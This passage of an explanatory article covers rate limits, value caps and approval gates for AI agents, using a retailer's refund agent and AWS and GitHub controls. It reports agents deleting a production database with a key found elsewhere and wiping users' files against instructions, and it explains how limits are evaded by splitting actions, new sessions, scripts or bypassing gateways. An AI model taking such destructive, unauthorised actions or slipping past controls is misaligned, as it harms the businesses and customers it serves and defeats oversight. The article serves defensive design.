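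Du and colleagues added these controls one at a time to measure their effects. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, 53.7% of attacks succeeded without any defence. Blocking actions that broke the user's rules cut this to 9.1%, and adding the list of permitted tools cut it to 5.9%. Adding the thresholds for holds cut it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On a set of telecom tasks, the thresholds left the attack success rate unchanged at 6.4%, while the agent completed slightly more of its work. Blocking accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks in both tests.

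Asking an agent to reconsider makes sense if an attacker has distracted it from the user's request. It may not help with a fault like the retailer's, where the agent could recheck each refund and reach the same wrong conclusion. RATION also raises a threshold by half after each intervention to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly, whereas pH doubles the delay with each further anomaly. If the refund agent handled the whole burst as one task under RATION, with a starting threshold of 30 calls, and insisted on continuing every time, it would face only eight interventions in 600 refunds. If it handled each complaint as a separate task, the counts would restart each time and might never reach the threshold.

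The tests of RATION had no human reviewer, although Du and colleagues suggest that a developer could ask the user to confirm a suspicious call. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly recommends that when an agent behaves unusually, the operator should pause its ability to act, require human approval and keep a record of its state for investigators. This recommendation is not based on an experiment.

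*Right to History* (2026) describes software that holds certain actions until a person approves them and treats a time-out as a rejection. After an approval, the software checks the agent's permissions again in case they changed during the wait. It holds only actions that match a rule, so an agent whose actions match none continues at full speed, however unusual its behaviour has become.

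## High-impact actions that a count of requests misses

A token bucket limits how many actions an agent takes, but not how much harm each one does. Suppose the refund agent can also delete the retailer's customer database. The deletion uses one bucket token, the same as a $10 refund. On a quiet afternoon the bucket holds 20 tokens, so the limiter lets the deletion through immediately. Refusing or delaying excess requests wouldn't stop it, because it is within the limit.

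If the most harmful action open to an agent causes a loss of *h*, the most it can cost the retailer in a period *t* is:

loss ≤ h × (b + r × t)

A smaller bucket and a slower rate reduce this figure, but it can't fall below *h* if the limiter lets even one such action through.

### A deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single request, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026). The founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage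 volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, using an access key it found in an unrelated file.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether the data was recoverable.

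Railway later recovered the deleted data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API.

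Crane complained that the API had neither a rate limit nor a waiting period for destructive operations. Of the two, only the waiting period would have helped, since any rate limit that allows normal work lets one request through. An access key with fewer permissions would have helped too. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered keys with less access but didn't make that option obvious.

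In a less serious case, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages on November 4, 2026. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the professor recovered them from Dropbox, which kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

### Charging for harm

Instead of one bucket token per action, the retailer could charge the loss it would suffer if the action were wrong, minus whatever it could recover:

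c = L × (1 − u)

Here *L* is the loss and *u* is the share of it that the retailer can recover by undoing the action. A wrong $50 refund that the retailer can't recall uses 50 bucket tokens. Under this formula, before Railway changed its API, deleting a volume through the website would have used few tokens because the owner could restore it, while the same deletion through the API would have used an extremely large number.

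For refunds, one bucket token then stands for one dollar. At the average refund of $50, a bucket of $1,000 that gains $1,500 an hour matches the earlier limits of 20 refunds at once and 30 an hour. The bound on the number of refunds becomes a bound on the money paid in *t* hours:

dollars paid ≤ 1,000 + 1,500 × t

The table shows how much money each of the two buckets, starting full, lets through in four kinds of fault before any new bucket tokens arrive.

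| Fault | Bucket that counts refunds | Bucket that counts dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 600 refunds of $50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 600 refunds of $500 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| One refund of $5,000 | $5,000 | nothing |
| 2,000 refunds of 50 cents | $10 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point and requests a $5,000 refund instead of $50. The dollar bucket never holds more than $1,000, so under the strict rule this refund is always excess. Refusing it prevents the loss. An ordinary delay would never end, because the bucket can't hold enough to release the refund. A limiter that delays excess requests therefore needs a separate rule that sends such refunds to a person.

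The loose rule, which lets a request borrow bucket tokens, would be a bad choice here. The retailer would pay the $5,000 refund immediately and lose the money. The bucket would then be at −$4,000, which would block every other refund for two hours and 40 minutes.

In the last row of the table, the dollar bucket does worse. It allows 2,000 tiny payments, which would take the reviewer 50 hours to check. The retailer can prevent this by requiring every refund to pass both buckets, but customers with ordinary claims will sometimes wait longer. If a $900 refund for a television leaves only $100 in the dollar bucket, a customer owed $200 has to wait four minutes.

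### Prices set in advance

A limiter can deduct more tokens for more harmful actions only if it can estimate the possible harm beforehand. A refund request includes the amount, but the request that deleted the PocketOS volume contained only a volume identifier, with nothing to show that the volume held a live database. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but a limiter that relied on the agent's risk estimate could have deducted very few tokens for this deletion.

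Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes a similar point in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. A language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent shouldn't make the final decision about risk, because an attacker could write text that causes it to rate a dangerous request as safe. AWS recommends fixed rules based on the kind of operation and the resource it affects, along with signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. The retailer could also make any action missing from its list of token amounts use the highest amount, so that a forgotten tool doesn't use too few rate-limit tokens.

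Some limiters deduct an estimate of a request's usage first and correct it later. For text tokens, AWS's *Rate limit metrics* describes a gateway that estimates the input before forwarding a request and records the actual usage after the response, so traffic can exceed the budget for a while. Going slightly over a text-token budget does little harm, but correcting the estimate later can't undo an agent's action, such as deleting a database.

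### Separate buckets for each kind of action

If all actions share a bucket, an agent can use the whole allowance on the most harmful one. Suppose a wrong email costs the retailer $1, a wrong refund $50 and a wrongly closed customer account $400. With the usual shared bucket, an agent could wrongly close 50 accounts in an hour, which would cost the retailer $20,000.

With a separate bucket for each kind of action *k*, the largest possible loss is the sum over all of them:

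loss ≤ Σ hₖ × (bₖ + rₖ × t)

If emails and refunds each keep a bucket of 20 and a rate of 30 an hour, and account closures get a bucket of one and a rate of one an hour, the worst hour costs $50 for emails, $2,500 for refunds and $800 for closures, or $3,350 in total. This lowers the maximum harm, but the agent can take up to 102 actions in that hour instead of 50, so the reviewer could have more to check.

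Tools that can produce the same result need to share a token bucket. If an agent has separate buckets for refunds and store credit, a fault can make it use up both allowances.

### A limit of zero

For irreversible actions, the retailer can set both the bucket size and the rate to zero. No action of that kind ever conforms, so the treatment of the excess decides what happens to all of them:

- If the limiter refuses the excess, the agent can never take the action.
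- If it holds each action for a fixed time and then releases it, the action gets a review window even on a quiet day.
- If it holds each action until someone approves it, the limiter has become an approval gate. Each approval works like one bucket token that only a person can add.

Railway's 48-hour period works like a fixed hold, but the data owner has to notice the deletion in time to cancel it. One customer saw deleted volumes still listed, kept repeating the command, and reported on Railway's support forum that deletions weren't working (meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The deletions were pending for 48 hours, and Railway had emailed a link for cancelling them. An agent could make the same mistake and start looking for another way to delete the data.

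The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. PocketOS's founder noticed quickly, but if nobody had looked at the system or the email until Monday, a 48-hour period would already have ended. A period measured in working days would prevent this, as it does for suspicious bank payments in the UK.

Each approval in an approval gate needs to apply to one particular action and work only once. Two AWS examples each meet one of these requirements. In AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a bank's agent needs an adviser's approval for each trade of $25,000 or more, and the trade uses up the approval. But the sample rule doesn't check which trade the adviser approved, so the agent could use approval for a $30,000 trade to make a different one. A rule for selling shares in AWS's *Temporal policies* checks the company and the number of shares,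 but it accepts the same approval repeatedly for an hour. The retailer would want to tie each approval to the refund's idempotency key and amount, and to prevent the agent from using the approval tool.

### Caps on total value

A fault that stays within the permitted rate can still become expensive. At 30 refunds of $50 an hour, a faulty agent never exceeds the dollar bucket's rate, and if nobody notices, it pays out $36,000 in a day. A cap on total value, *C*, stops it sooner. The limiter adds up all the payments in the last *T* hours and allows a new one only if:

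payments in the last T hours + new payment ≤ C

If the retailer normally refunds up to $12,000 in a working day, it could set the cap at $15,000 in 24 hours. The faulty agent would reach that cap after ten hours. The retailer could also cap the total refunded to each account, which would catch a customer who finds a way to get the same small refund every hour.

A limit on the total transferred within a time window can still allow large totals over a longer period. An example policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* refuses a transfer if it would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000. With transfers of 1,000, the first two pass and the third doesn't. But an agent that stays just below this limit can transfer almost 36,000 in an hour. AWS's windows can be no longer than 24 hours, so no window can cover all the payments a fault makes over a week.

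When the agent reaches the cap, the retailer can refuse further refunds until earlier payments leave the window, or hold them for a person to review. If the agent rarely reaches the cap, the reviewer would get few cases, each with evidence that something unusual had happened that day.

### Splitting an action into smaller ones

An agent can avoid a limit on large actions by splitting them into smaller ones. If the retailer requires approval for refunds of $500 or more, a fraudulent customer could persuade the agent to issue ten refunds of $499. A token bucket that counts dollars limits this better than an approval threshold, because ten small refunds use as many bucket tokens as one large refund of the same total.

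The bank example from AWS combines its approval threshold with a cap of $60,000 per session. The agent could still make three trades of $19,999, totaling $59,997, without approval. The bank could close this gap by requiring approval for every trade once the running total passes $25,000.

Splitting works best across separate counters, because their allowances add up. Twenty agents, each with its own bucket measured in dollars, could together pay $20,000 at once and $50,000 in the first hour. A combined limit prevents this, but AWS's time-based rules count each session separately. A session is a set of related calls that share an identifier the caller supplies, and a new identifier starts a new count. AWS warns that this kind of limit therefore won't stop a caller who wants to get around it.

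Even an honest agent could avoid the cap by accident. AWS recommends keeping sessions as short as possible, since each can handle only one authorization request at a time. If the retailer starts a new session for each complaint, each session begins with an empty history, so the cap never applies to the combined refunds of different customers. The retailer would need to keep a separate daily total in its payment system.

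### One request that starts a script

An agent with shell access can write a short program that acts thousands of times, but a request limiter counts the command that starts the program as one action. Cross reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross doesn't say how many commands the agent used, but at more than 460 files a second it almost certainly didn't request each deletion separately.

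The retailer can count refunds at the payment system, which receives 600 refunds whether they come from one script or 600 tool calls. For other actions, the limit has to be applied at the database, the file system or whatever else the script would change. If none of these can count or delay actions, the agent shouldn't have permission to change them directly.

A gateway also misses requests that go around it. AWS's time-based rules apply only to calls that pass through its gateway, although AWS describes them as impossible for an agent to bypass. The PocketOS agent sent its request to Railway from a command line, using a key it had found. A gateway in front of the agent's normal tools wouldn't have counted that request, no matter how many tokens a deletion required.

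### Controls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running AI agents. Its policy system has been generally available since March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The system checks each tool call at a gateway outside the agent's code and allows or denies it.

AWS also offers ordinary rate limits for the same gateway. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that an operator can give each caller, target or tool its own bucket, and that a rate of zero blocks all matching traffic. An operator could block a dangerous tool this way, but the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limit service is unavailable, so AWS tells customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. The policy system is safer for this purpose because it denies any request that no rule permits.

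The time-based rules, which AWS calls temporal policies, can limit the number or total value of actions, require an approval, or enforce a pause between actions. They refuse any action that breaks them, and the agent has to try again later. One rule in the bank example stops the agent from trading if the adviser hasn't interacted with it for 15 minutes. For the retailer, such a rule would prevent an overnight burst, but it would also block every overnight refund. A fault that began while the reviewer was talking to the agent could continue for 15 minutes after the conversation ended.

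Operators should check that a rule counts what they intend. The code printed with AWS's $60,000 cap adds up a cost field from requests for market prices, not from trades. If a bank copied the code unchanged, its agent might trade without ever reaching the cap. AWS offers a mode that records what a rule would have decided without enforcing it, which could reveal this kind of error before the rule takes effect.

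AWS also has a payment service for agents. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a spending budget and an expiry time, and the service denies further payments once either is reached. The budget caps total spending, but like the other caps it covers only one session.

None of these limits automatically sends the excess to a reviewer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends dividing actions into three tiers to decide when to involve a person. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notify an operator when they carry out medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. If nobody answers an approval request, it should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which AWS says usually means blocking the action.

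The first guidance page lets an agent make a low-risk, reversible change alone, while the second suggests that a reviewer approve even low-risk changes. If a coding agent edits hundreds of files, the second rule could produce so many routine requests that people approve them without looking, a problem AWS itself warns about.

### Limits and review gates on GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets AI agents do work on software projects automatically, such as sorting reports of problems. The agents can read a project but not change it. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, they submit each proposed change to a separate system, which checks it before carrying it out. A script that an agent writes has the same read-only access, so running one doesn't get around the limits.

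That system has a separate limit for each kind of action. By default, a run can create one issue (a report or task), update one and close one, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. It can assign work to only one other agent. If each agent could start three more, five rounds would produce 363 new agents, instead of five under the default limit. GitHub doesn't undo completed changes when a later one fails, so a low limit also reduces what someone might have to repair by hand.

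GitHub also uses delays, but to spread out the load rather than to allow time for review. It waits ten seconds between assignments to agents and five seconds between starting other workflows, and operators can't switch these delays off. Five assignments take about 40 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a reviewer to look at the first one.

An operator can require human approval before a sensitive action. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes another option, in which changes to protected files can become an issue for a person to review. A set of changes that affects more than 100 files fails, though this limit is configurable. An agent can change 99 important files without exceeding the limit, so the list of protected files matters more for high-impact changes.

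Another limit cancels workflow runs when a user starts too many within about an hour. By default, it exempts people with permission to change the project, so it mostly restrains outsiders.

GitHub also advises operators to match the agents' pace to how much people can review. GitHub's *Example* reports that project maintainers who got too much automated work ran the agents less often instead of switching them off. This keeps the review queue short without refusing or delaying anything, but it only works for tasks that the agent can do less often. It wouldn't work for handling a retailer's complaints, for example, because the retailer can't choose how many customers complain.

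The table shows how each control treats an action that exceeds the limit or needs approval.

| Control | What it limits | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, gateway rate limits | requests, text tokens or open connections | refused |
| AWS, temporal policies | number, value or order of actions in a session | refused |
| AWS, payment sessions | total spending and time | refused |
| AWS, recommended approval tier | high-risk or irreversible actions | sent to a person |
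| GitHub, limits by kind of action | often one per run | not carried out |
| GitHub, built-in delays | pace of assignments and new workflows | delayed by seconds |
| GitHub, limit per user | workflow runs in a time window | cancelled |
| GitHub, review gates | actions chosen by the operator | sent to a person |

### How many actions need a person

People can review every irreversible action only if such actions are rare. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, the best available measurement, 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

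For a company whose agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, 0.8% is 80 calls. At the refund reviewer's pace of 40 an hour, checking those 80 takes two hours, while checking every call would take 250. If each irreversible action needs ten minutes of careful thought, the 80 calls take more than 13 hours, which two people can still manage.

The company first has to identify those 80 calls. Suppose its rules catch all of them but also flag 5% of the reversible ones by mistake. That adds 496 false alarms, so the reviewer has 576 calls to check, which takes more than 14 hours even at 90 seconds each. Only one in seven would be irreversible, so the reviewer would spend most of that time approving harmless actions. Reducing false alarms may therefore save more time than hiring another reviewer.

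Claude estimated the 0.8% by classifying each call from its context. It couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, and it tended to overestimate human involvement. Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on details outside the call, as with Railway's two ways of deleting a volume. The sample covers only one company's models, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

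Human involvement was also lower for complex tasks, where one might want it most. Anthropic found some form of it in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when a task has many steps, and experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks.

The irreversible share may have changed since then. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools were associated with medium-stakes occupations, but financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. Many of the changes these tools make are easy to undo, so irreversible actions may not have grown at the same rate.

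An average across all agents is a poor guide for the retailer. If its agent makes four tool calls per complaint, and one of them pays a refund that the retailer can't recall, a quarter of its actions are irreversible. The amount at stake is a more useful basis for choosing what to review. If 2% of the 240 refunds on a busy day are for $500 or more, the reviewer gets about five of them and can spend ten minutes on each in under an hour. The dollar bucket and the daily cap limit the losses from the rest.
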